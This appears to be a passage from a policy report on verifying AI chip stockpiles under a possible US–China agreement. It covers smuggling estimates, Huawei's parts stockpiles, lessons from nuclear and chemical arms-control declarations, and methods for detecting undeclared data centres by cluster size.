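| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | about 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Zakaria | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's central estimate is 466,000 physical chips. Its estimate of computing power is higher than Zakaria's mainly because Epoch AI thinks more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

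Epoch AI reaches its figure in two ways. One starts with chips that left legal supply chains outside China. Indictments and press investigations describe about 157,000 such chips, with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. Nearly 90 per cent of that computing power comes from two cases, one of which is Megaspeed. In the other, the US Justice Department accuses employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. Prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment that servers worth $510 million reached China, although they also say that most of the front company's orders went there.

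Epoch AI discounts these allegations for possible errors, then scales up the result to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators have detected between 10 and 80 per cent of the total, with a median of 25 per cent. Nobody has measured this rate for chips, so Epoch AI draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed rate, since 10 per cent implies eight times as much smuggling as 80 per cent.

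The other method starts with sellers inside China. Reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* found roughly 70 to 100 sellers of banned chips in 2024. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of sellers by the likely number of chips each sells per year, from about 200 to 12,000, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases.

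The agreement between the two routes is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because they share several cases and both depend on what journalists found. Epoch AI averages the two estimates, which it acknowledges also narrows the range. If the routes are not independent, the true uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Smuggled chips do not increase the world total, because Nvidia counted them as sold when it shipped them, but they should be counted under China. Before 30 April 2026, Epoch AI's figure for China left them out, and most were probably under "Other". Adding 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents to the 1.12 million in Koopmanschap and Barten's tally would raise China's holding to about 1.8 million, more than a third of it smuggled. Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres, which is generally legal, and those chips would appear on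 the host country's declaration.

Small-scale smuggling has continued openly. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts and came through companies without the relevant credentials.

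### Huawei's chips and the parts in its warehouses

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, matters more for verification than its share of the world's computing power suggests. Epoch AI estimates in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 output equals 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has become China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper.

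Outside estimates of that output differ widely. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* called 800,000 chips in 2025 a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimates. For this one company in that one year, those estimates are therefore at least 400,000 chips below Epoch AI's central figure.

Analysts can check chip counts against imported parts. When investigators took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, they found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI reports that Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through a company called Sophgo, in breach of American export controls. Chinese firms had also stockpiled about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks of high-bandwidth memory before controls on memory took effect.

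Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 per cent of the memory, or 10.4 million stacks. By the end of 2025 Huawei had put 6.1 million stacks into chips, with four in each of 300,000 Ascend 910Bs and eight in each of 610,000 910Cs. Epoch AI also assumes that one package in five fails, which brings the total used to 7.6 million. At the same failure rate, the remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

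Small changes to these assumptions have large effects. If Huawei received 90 per cent of the stockpile instead of 80, the leftover memory would be enough for about 410,000 chips. Smuggled memory adds uncertainty. Epoch AI infers the amount from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and calls the result highly speculative.

A baseline declaration that listed only finished chips would omit all this memory and any dies in storage. A state could declare its chips honestly and then assemble several hundred thousand more from parts it already had, so declarations would need to cover memory and dies too. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpile during 2026, so there would probably be fewer old parts to find under an agreement that began later.

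### Records that a state could falsify

Governments have the most control over records that their own companies keep. A false entry is easier to catch if someone in another country has recorded the same transaction.

| Record | Who could falsify it | What a rival state could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's sales | Nvidia or its distributors, possibly under American pressure | TSMC's production in Taiwan, and memory makers' deliveries |
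| Google's and Amazon's own chips | The designer, which is usually also the owner | TSMC's orders and, for Google, Broadcom's accounts |
| Huawei's output | Huawei and its Chinese suppliers, possibly under Chinese pressure | Past deliveries of foreign wafers and memory |
| Imports and exports | Either country's customs service, or a trader who mislabels the goods | The other country's customs records |

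Chinese customs data shows $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian data shows only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. If the importers had also mislabelled the servers, instead of declaring them correctly to Chinese customs, the two figures might have matched.

The United States and China would each have reason to distrust the other's figures. Google designs its TPUs, owns nearly all of them and uses many itself, so Chinese inspectors would have few customers' records to compare with Google's. They could ask TSMC for its records, although Taiwan's government might refuse. American inspectors can currently check part of Huawei's output against records of foreign memory, but that check is disappearing. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, of which about 240,000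 would use high-bandwidth memory made in China and another 750,000 would use a slower type that Chinese factories could also supply. Once Huawei buys all its dies and memory from Chinese suppliers, every record of how many chips it makes will be in China.

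## What past arms-control declarations caught and missed

Since the 1970s, governments have declared uranium, plutonium, missiles and nerve agents to rivals or to international inspectors, and in several cases later events showed how complete the first declaration had been. No one has tried a baseline declaration of AI chips, so these cases are the closest evidence on how one might turn out.

In a review of nuclear treaties, Baker finds no major violations that the strongest verification systems failed to detect. Those systems are the IAEA's inspections under the Additional Protocol (an agreement that lets inspectors visit almost any location in a country), the on-site inspections of the later US–Soviet missile treaties, and a worldwide network of sensors that monitors for nuclear tests. This is limited evidence that the systems work, because few states have tried to evade them. Iran is the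 only state known to have pursued nuclear weapons while applying an Additional Protocol, which it had signed but never ratified.

From the early 1970s, before the Additional Protocol, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons declared their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors checked the accounts at the declared sites. Baker knows of no state that tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from one of those sites, but Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria built secret facilities elsewhere that the inspections did not find. The negotiators had left this gap partly because they expected intelligence agencies to notice secret plants and report them.

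Inspectors still depend on outside help to find undeclared facilities. Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated facilities that turned out to be undeclared. Tips from intelligence agencies prompted the investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran, and in Iraq the inspectors had special powers after a war. Evaluations are slow even under the Additional Protocol. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether undeclared material existed in 60 of the 132 states that had a protocol in force.

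### Missiles that left before the count

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side declared its missiles and sites to the other in the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base*. According to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), the Soviet Union declared 133 facilities and the United States 31. Inspectors visited all of them in the first 90 days, and by May 1991 the two sides had destroyed 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles. A table from the Federation of American Scientists shows that the number destroyed matched the number declared for every type.

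The Soviet list included 239 SS-23 missiles. Two years before the signing, the Soviet Union had given another 72 to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997), and the United States did not learn of them until 1990. The American congressman Henry Hyde complained that Moscow had announced in October 1989 that it had finished destroying its SS-23s, five months before the 72 came to light (Hyde (1990), in *The SS-23 Issue*). American officials asked about the missiles only after an East German news report (Roanoke Times, 1990), and by then the communist government in East Berlin had fallen. Inspectors had been visiting East Germany and Czechoslovakia, but they went only to the Soviet sites on the list.

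Moscow argued that it had broken no rule, because it transferred the missiles before signing the treaty and the three recipients had not joined it. Washington replied that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith. The 72 missiles were about 4 per cent of the Soviet missiles that the treaty would otherwise have covered, too few to change the nuclear balance. Four per cent of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Koopmanschap and Barten's count would be roughly 800,000, more than xAI owned at the end of 2025. A government could create the same gap by sending chips to a state outside the agreement shortly before signing and truthfully declaring the rest. Recovering such exports can also take years. In 1997 Bulgaria and Slovakia were still refusing to destroy their remaining SS-23s, citing cost, the environment and national security.

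The INF Treaty's other known failure involved new missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* records that the State Department reported Russia in violation every year from 2014 to 2018. Baker notes that the accusation came about five years after Russia began developing the missile, but thinks American monitoring was probably adequate, since Russia had still deployed fewer than 100 of them five years after the accusation. Flight tests help to expose a new missile and are hard for a state to avoid, whereas an owner of hidden chips does not need to test them where a rival can watch.

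The parties to START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, exchanged data in January 1995 and spent 120 days that spring inspecting every declared facility, according to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1997). The most serious US concern was whether a rocket that used a missile's first stage to launch satellites still counted as a missile. If it did not, a party could have taken missiles off the list by assigning them to civilian use. In September 1995 the parties agreed that such rockets counted. A chip agreement would need a similar rule for accelerators that an owner says are running weather forecasts.

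The United States and Russia no longer exchange such lists under any treaty. New START, the last agreement limiting their long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes a return to the old treaty-based approach as unlikely to work with three nuclear "peers" instead of two.

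### Iraq's changing declarations

Before the Gulf War, the IAEA inspected a few declared facilities at Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre twice a year, which together occupied little more than a quarter of the site. In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare all its nuclear-weapons-usable material and related equipment, and gave inspectors authority to check. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), written by a member of the team that planned the inspections, lists what Iraq then admitted.

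| Date in 1991 | What Iraq declared |
|---|---|
| 18 April | No nuclear material usable in weapons |
| 27 April | Some nuclear material and facilities that the IAEA had not known about |
| 7 July | Three methods of enriching uranium, and nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium |
| 14 July | The factories that made equipment for the programme |
| 28 July | A further list of nuclear material |
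| 14 October | Research on the weapon itself |
| 21 October | That the Al Atheer site was built to serve the weapons programme |

Another IAEA account, reproduced by FAS, is harsher about the 27 April declaration, calling it "selective" and limited to material Iraq had already reported. According to the IAEA, the first inspection team, in May, was supposed to check the declaration for both accuracy and completeness. Accuracy was easier to check, as the team soon located most of the material the IAEA already knew about and Iraqi staff helped with the measurements.

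The completeness check began at Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, when inspectors noticed that the site's electricity supply was far too large for that purpose. Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs, which were magnets for enriching uranium, outside Tuwaitha just after the team had left. Soldiers kept the second team out of the camp where the magnets were, and when they let the inspectors in three days later, the magnets were gone. The inspectors went unannounced to another camp and were refused entry again, but two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back gate. Two colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment. Iraq made its July declaration within days, under a Security Council deadline.

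It took far longer to establish that nothing important was left out. According to Iraq's own account, which the IAEA circulated, Iraq made its "Full, Final, and Complete Declaration" in September 1996 and last amended it in August 1997, and inspections took 5,057 person-days. A document published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reports that no key nuclear disarmament issues were outstanding in December 1998. That was more than seven years after the first declaration, in a defeated country under sanctions. Neither the United States nor China would give foreign inspectors comparable powers over its chips.

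False declarations still helped the inspectors, because each one gave them something specific to disprove. In Baker's example, Syria told the IAEA that it had bought a large amount of barite, a mineral that blocks radiation, for hospital treatment rooms. The shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed the building that the IAEA later judged "very likely" to have been a secret reactor. Inspectors could similarly check each entry in a detailed chip declaration against sales, customs and electricity records.

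### Working out what a state produced in the past

Inspectors in North Korea and South Africa had to compare each country's first declaration with years of unmonitored production, as chip inspectors would have to do.

North Korea told the IAEA in May 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from spent reactor fuel, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors could test this because plutonium dates itself. One form, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241, and half of it does so in about 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the separation took place:

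americium-241 atoms per plutonium-241 atom = 2^(years ÷ 14.3) − 1

The ratio is about 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. Samples from the North Korean plant pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. North Korea had therefore made more plutonium than it declared, as Baker also notes, but the ratio could not show how much more. To find out, the IAEA asked in February 1993 to examine two suspected waste stores. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it was leaving the NPT. The highest American estimates of the missing plutonium were enough for one or two bombs.

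South Africa sent its first inventory to the IAEA in late 1991, after joining the NPT that July. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had secretly built six nuclear bombs and taken them apart before joining. The IAEA had to decide whether the declared stock of highly enriched uranium was all that the enrichment plant had ever made. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, the kind that bombs need, and leave waste that contains less of it, so the sum resembles the one for unaccounted chips:

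uranium-235 in the product = uranium-235 in the feed − uranium-235 left in the waste

This is difficult because there is so much waste. In a plant with 400 tonnes of it, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the measured uranium-235 content would shift the result by 40 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. South Africa's figures at first showed an apparent discrepancy. Inspectors went through the plant's old operating logs, interviewed staff and visited whatever they asked to see, and in 1993 the IAEA concluded that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced.

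The first nuclear declarations of South Africa and North Korea both contained discrepancies. South Africa's came from ordinary accounting error and North Korea's from cheating, but inspectors could tell which was which only when South Africa opened its sites and North Korea did not. South Africa's logs were also valuable because operators had written most of them long before anyone expected to show them to inspectors. Chip makers' shipping ledgers from before an agreement have the same advantage, which is a reason to copy them before a government has a motive to alter them.

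### Chemical weapons destroyed late, and some never declared

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. Each member had to declare its chemical weapons within 30 days of joining and destroy them while inspectors watched. Members had to destroy 1 per cent of the most dangerous category within three years of the treaty taking effect, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and everything within ten. A member could ask for up to five more years, until April 2012.

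Albania was the first country to finish destroying its chemical weapons. It had only 16 tonnes, yet it missed the original deadline of April 2007 by more than two months. Russia, which had declared about 40,000 tonnes, finished in September 2017. The United States, which had declared about 28,000 tonnes, finished in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. A shortage of money delayed Russia, and in the United States people living near the depots fought plans to burn the weapons there. Neither delay hid any weapons, because the chemicals stayed in declared depots that inspectors could visit. Shredding AI chips would be far simpler than neutralising nerve agent, but chip owners would have more reason to delay, because working chips earn them money, whereas the chemical stocks were a burden.

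Russia's destruction of its declared chemical weapons proved little on its own about whether it had others. Less than six months after it finished, a nerve agent from the Novichok family poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain accused Russia of having kept an undeclared programme, which Russia denied.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. Under international supervision, foreign ships and plants removed and destroyed all of it by early 2016. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the convention's inspections, had meanwhile set up a team to check the declaration, and Syria amended it at least 17 times in response to the team's questions. The organisation's investigators later attributed sarin attacks in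 March 2017 to the Syrian air force, so Syria had either kept some sarin or made more. The team was never able to confirm that the declaration was complete while Bashar al-Assad remained in power. He fell in December 2024, and the new authorities promised to cooperate with inspectors.

Inspectors cannot plan on the kinds of events that have brought omissions from past declarations to light. East Germany's came out after a change of government and Iraq's after it lost a war, and a full account of Syria's became possible only when Assad fell.

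### Where chips differ from plutonium and missiles

According to Baker, nuclear and AI verification both involve sensitive information, private companies as well as governments, accounts of physical objects, and equipment with both peaceful and forbidden uses. But some of the methods that worked best in the cases above have no equivalent for chips.

Nuclear work leaves physical evidence. Inspectors who swabbed three undeclared sites in Iran found particles of processed uranium that the government struggled to explain. Because plutonium decays at a known rate, inspectors can also check a state's claim about when it was separated. Baker sees no obvious counterpart in AI. Once a training run ends and the chips leave, swabbing the site will reveal nothing about the run. Evidence on old chips comes mostly from serial numbers and sales records, which people can falsify.

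Chip production, however, is easier to reconstruct than Iraq's uranium supply, which came partly from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and partly from Iraq's own phosphate ore. The most advanced chips come from very few factories, which Baker counts among the main differences between the two fields. This advantage is greatest for chips made abroad and shrinks when a country makes its own, as China increasingly does.

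Chips also have many more civilian owners. The 164 facilities declared under the INF Treaty belonged to two governments' missile forces and their suppliers, so each government knew what it was declaring. A government declaring chips would first have to collect the information from cloud companies, universities and resellers, and could leave some out by honest mistake. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda with McKeon, 2026) warns AI researchers against confusing two kinds of nuclear verification. IAEA inspectors go inside a state to check that its civilian nuclear work stays civilian, while arms-control treaties let states check each other's compliance with an agreed limit. A chip declaration would need both, because a rival would be relying on a list that the declaring state had compiled from private owners.

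Inspectors would also have less time to find hidden chips than hidden plutonium. Plutonium-239, the main ingredient of a plutonium bomb, takes about 24,000 years to lose half its quantity, so a stock found after ten years could still be used in a weapon. Chips lose most of their commercial value within years. If a chip inquiry took as long as the one in Iraq, the owner could have finished using the hidden chips before inspectors had checked the whole list. The IAEA times its visits to catch a diversion before the state could complete a weapon, at intervals of one, three or twelve months depending on the material. A few hundred thousand hidden chips could pass some of the proposed thresholds within hours, too quickly for any schedule of visits to catch. Inspectors would therefore have to find the chips before a training run began.

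The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount that matters, though critics cited by Baker think a bomb could need as little as 1 kilogram. Iraq had secretly produced six grams, clearly too little for a weapon. No comparable figure exists for chips, and any figure would have to fall as algorithms improved.

### How much uncertainty states will accept

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the 1963 negotiations over a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed visits to suspicious sites. Moscow offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. Daley points out that neither number came from science. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. That gap was not the only dispute, but the talks failed to produce a full ban, and the treaty signed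 that year left out underground tests. A limit on unaccounted chips would also be a political judgement, because no inquiry removes all doubt.

Panda and McKeon warn against worst-case thinking and planning. They accept that governments cannot ignore the worst possibilities when a technology is dangerous enough, and that American fear of a Soviet first strike never really went away. But uncertainty about an adversary's capabilities can also encourage harmful decisions. Their warning is a reason not to treat every missing chip as part of a hidden cluster. Scher and colleagues propose counting a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction, which leans towards the worst case. The rule makes sense as a way to get owners to hand over their scrap. But if used to estimate a rival's stockpile, it would make nearly every state appear to be cheating, because every state has lost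 or scrapped chips without keeping proof. Under the same reasoning, South Africa's apparent discrepancy would have counted as a hidden bomb.

Daley is less hopeful that better technology will settle such doubts. Access that reassures one side can expose the other's secrets, while limits on access leave doubt. Better AI tools for analysing the data help to catch violations, but they also let inspectors infer more about everything else they see. Domestic opponents can then use any remaining doubt to demand more access. Daley's central claim is that these problems reinforce each other in AI, so that progress on one can make another worse. Daley applies this to a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and the declarations would be compared with chip inventories. Such an agreement would be less demanding than a cap on capability,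 because each side could keep developing AI as long as it gave warning.

The comparison with nuclear arms control may also fail for a deeper reason. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that the other could destroy it, so neither expected to win by cheating a little. Daley argues that if a lead in AI could bring lasting dominance, the leader would have little reason to accept even a duty to warn. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues more broadly that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, think governing AI at home is more urgent than international frameworks. For existing chips, domestic and international governance overlap, because a government with no record of its domestic clusters could not make an accurate declaration even if it wanted to.

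Panda and McKeon advise doing the technical work now, even if an agreement looks unlikely. Chemical weapons offer a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1989 to exchange data on their stocks and try out inspection procedures, more than seven years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. Baker similarly recommends starting with an incomplete system whose gaps governments can close later, because each of the strongest systems in nuclear arms control grew out of a weaker one.

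## How well undeclared data centers can be found

A state that suspects a rival has undeclared chips can look for the building that houses them or for someone who knows about it. In the nuclear cases, inspectors seldom found a secret site without an outside tip. An AI data centre should be easier to find than a uranium laboratory because its chips use a lot of electricity and turn almost all of it into heat, which the operator has to remove. How much easier depends mainly on the size of the data centre.

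In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Akash Wasil and co-authors distinguish national technical means, which need little or no access to the suspect state, from methods that need its approval or rules about hardware. A government hiding a data center will not approve a search for it, and old chips were made before any such rules. Rivals therefore depend mostly on national technical means to find undeclared sites.

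### The outward signs at each size

An H100 draws 700 watts. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about a kilowatt per chip to include the other equipment in the server, so 10,000 chips need about 10 megawatts (MW) day and night.

| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Steady power | What an observer sees from outside | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large hall or several buildings, with a substation and rows of generators and cooling units | Ordinary large data centres, smelters, the biggest cryptocurrency mines |
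| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a building of about 2,000 square metres | Hundreds of other data centres, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospitals |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on a roof or concrete pad | Hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | Any of millions of mid-size commercial buildings |

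The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) describes what a trained analyst looks for at the largest sites in images with a resolution of 50 centimetres or finer. Cooling towers have big round fans on top, backup generators stand in evenly spaced rows along the main hall, and substations appear as grey lots full of thin steel frames. A building of the same size surrounded only by lorries and loading bays is probably a warehouse.

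The best clue to a 10 MW data center is a cooling system that is unusually large for the building. Cooling towers are economic only above about 5 to 10 MW, and in the United States they are common only on very large buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 43 per cent of American commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A bank of towers beside a building of about 2,000 square metres is therefore unusual. But there are several million smaller buildings, so even 3 per cent is a large number, and an analyst would have to consider the size of the towers as well as their presence.

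The mismatch disappears at 1 MW, because data centers of that size use the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and mid-size offices. A 100 kW data center has no distinctive features to photograph.

Searching electricity records would also turn up many sites to check. Data centres use power at a nearly constant rate, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, with 70 per cent confidence, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Pilz and Heim thought the first range was probably too low, because they were missing company-owned and Chinese sites. Other users, such as cryptocurrency mines, also draw constant power. American officials have identified 137 of these mines, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each.

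Inspectors could visit every large data centre, but not every small one. If a team needed three days per site and worked 250 days a year, 16 teams could visit 1,325 sites in a year, while 30,000 sites would take about 360 teams. Even then, inspectors would miss any hidden data centre that was not on their list.

Newer chips do more computing with the same power, so a site of a given wattage can hold more computing capacity every year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the improvement at a factor of 1.34 a year, a doubling in less than two and a half years. *Google Omaha*, an entry in Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW today and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in late 2028. At the later ratio, 10 MW would support about 23,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. A detection limit that stays at 10 MW would therefore miss larger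 and larger clusters, and the newest chips in the legacy stock would be the hardest to find.

### A classifier that found every site above 10 MW

Koopmanschap and Barten claim that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 MW. This claim rests on one piece of open research, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program for recognising data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every facility above 10 MW in Clymer's sample and missed all four below it, of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Clymer's notes describe the smallest as a small university cluster.

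Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many sites above 10 MW the sample contained, and the strength of the result depends on that number. If a classifier finds all n sites in a test, the highest miss rate that is still consistent with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That is 26 per cent for 10 sites, about 10 per cent for 30 and 3 per cent for 100. They also do not report how often the classifier mistook another building for a data centre. This matters for a nationwide search, because an error rate of 1 per cent across a million buildings would produce 10,000 false alarms.

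The classifier missed all four sites in the sample below 10 MW, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the smallest site the classifier could recognise might be anywhere in that range. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, so these results don't show whether the classifier would recognise one.

Sorting a set of images is easier than searching a whole country for data centres. The Federation of American Scientists considers automated detection of data centres "primarily conceptual" for now, because it would need a lot of training imagery and because other industrial buildings look similar.

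Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a single open study can prove that detection is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents, but not that it is impossible below that. Someone with better images or more time might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished abilities. Commercial sensors are improving too. In March 2026, SatVu launched a satellite that records heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres, which the Federation of American Scientists expects to be sharp enough to show useful signs of a working data centre. Other techniques look less promising for a search. The heavy data traffic of a training run stays inside the building, so intercepted communications would give at most a weak signal. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be close to the site, so they are only useful for checking sites already under suspicion.

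Clymer's result may also be too optimistic, because Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the facility. They think a state would find it difficult to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000. They describe active concealment as under-investigated and highly uncertain. Nobody has published a detection test on a data centre that its owner was trying to hide, so no one outside government can say how much concealment raises the size a data centre can reach without being found.

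### Finding sites from documents

Epoch AI learns of sites for its catalogue through news, rumours and existing databases rather than by scanning satellite images, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. It then looks for each site in published images and, if that fails, uses AI tools to search documents such as permits for a more precise address. Once its researchers have located a site, they use images to date the construction and count the cooling units. Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, the catalogue, treats buildings as one data centre if they are near each other, usually less than 10 kilometres apart, and share an operator or hardware owner.

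Epoch AI's search had located 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but this is not a detection rate, because the search covered only very large sites, many of which their owners had announced. According to 404 Media, Epoch AI also told readers that some sites would be too obscure to appear in any news story or database, and that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to significant computing power. That threshold is ten times the size at which Clymer's classifier began to fail. Clymer's program had to recognise a data centre in an image, while Epoch AI first had to learn that the site existed.

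Similarly, a Federation of American Scientists analyst who examined two known sites, and who had contributed to Epoch AI's catalogue, doubts that satellite images can reveal even very large data centres to someone who doesn't already know where they are, because the buildings can look too generic. Images are much better for checking what an owner says about a known site. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed that the foundations were unfinished. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35 gas turbines where the company had permission for 15. A foreign state could refuse such a flight over its territory.

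Estimates of a site's capacity are rougher. Epoch AI's cooling model estimated about 200 to 500 MW for Colossus, which has a published capacity of 300 MW. An inspector with only that range could not tell whether the owner of a declared site had failed to report a quarter of its chips. Images can therefore help to find undeclared buildings but are of little use for detecting undeclared chips in a declared one.

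When an agreement starts, inspectors could search several years of archived satellite images for large sites built before the limit was agreed. Building such a site changes a large area of land and usually takes 18 to 30 months, and old images are easier for outsiders to get than new ones. Inspectors would probably miss smaller data centres, which can occupy existing buildings.

### Staff, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

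People may be the best source on small sites, because what they know does not depend on the size of the cooling equipment. Scher and colleagues list people who would know about a data centre, including AI researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors. They expect even a compartmentalised state project to involve many staff, some of whom might talk even if the state had picked them for discretion. They also argue that states would sign a strict agreement only if fear of AI were widespread, and that some people working on a secret project would share that fear.

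The number of people matters a great deal. If each of n people who know about a site has an independent chance p of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person on a project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 99 per cent with 500 people and 39 per cent with 50. If the state chooses loyal staff and each person's chance falls to 0.1 per cent, the figures are 39 and 5 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten expect small facilities to leave fewer traces, partly for this reason. These figures assume that people decide independently, which is unlikely within one project because they share an employer and fear the same punishment.

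Three of Baker and colleagues' six verification layers depend on people, while satellite images are among the "less robust" supplements. They consider the human layers the quickest to set up, because these need no new technology and have precedents, but they say it is unclear how effective any of the three would be. The effectiveness of whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are, and that of interviews depends on whether staff can lie without the interviewer noticing. Other states may also find it hard to check one government's secret intelligence. Baker and colleagues' summary lists specific research problems for chips and sensors but none for the human layers, partly because their research is unclassified.

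The evidence that human sources work comes from other fields and from chip smuggling. Intelligence tips led to several of the IAEA's discoveries of secret nuclear sites, but the success rate is unknown because the record includes only sites that were eventually exposed. Reporters and prosecutors have documented well over 100,000 smuggled AI chips, which shows that people in the trade talk or leave records, but those cases mostly exposed sellers and shipments. In the Megaspeed case, investigators identified the importer and counted the missing processors but did not know which building they were in.

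### Ratings by cluster size

Scher and colleagues rate their detection methods separately for a government searching its own territory and for states checking each other. The main ratings for states checking each other are below.

| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' mandatory reports | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
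| Sales and supply records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat | No | No |
| Power monitoring | Very useful | Very useful | No | No | No |
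| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Monitoring the black market | No | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Location tracking through chip software | No | No | No | Somewhat | Somewhat |

Methods that depend on physical signs stop being useful between 10,000 and 100 H100-equivalents, which agrees with Koopmanschap and Barten. Below that size, Scher and colleagues rely on paper records and people. Some of the high ratings would not hold for a site that a government was hiding. Mandatory reporting, for instance, does not help if the state owns the site and does not report it.

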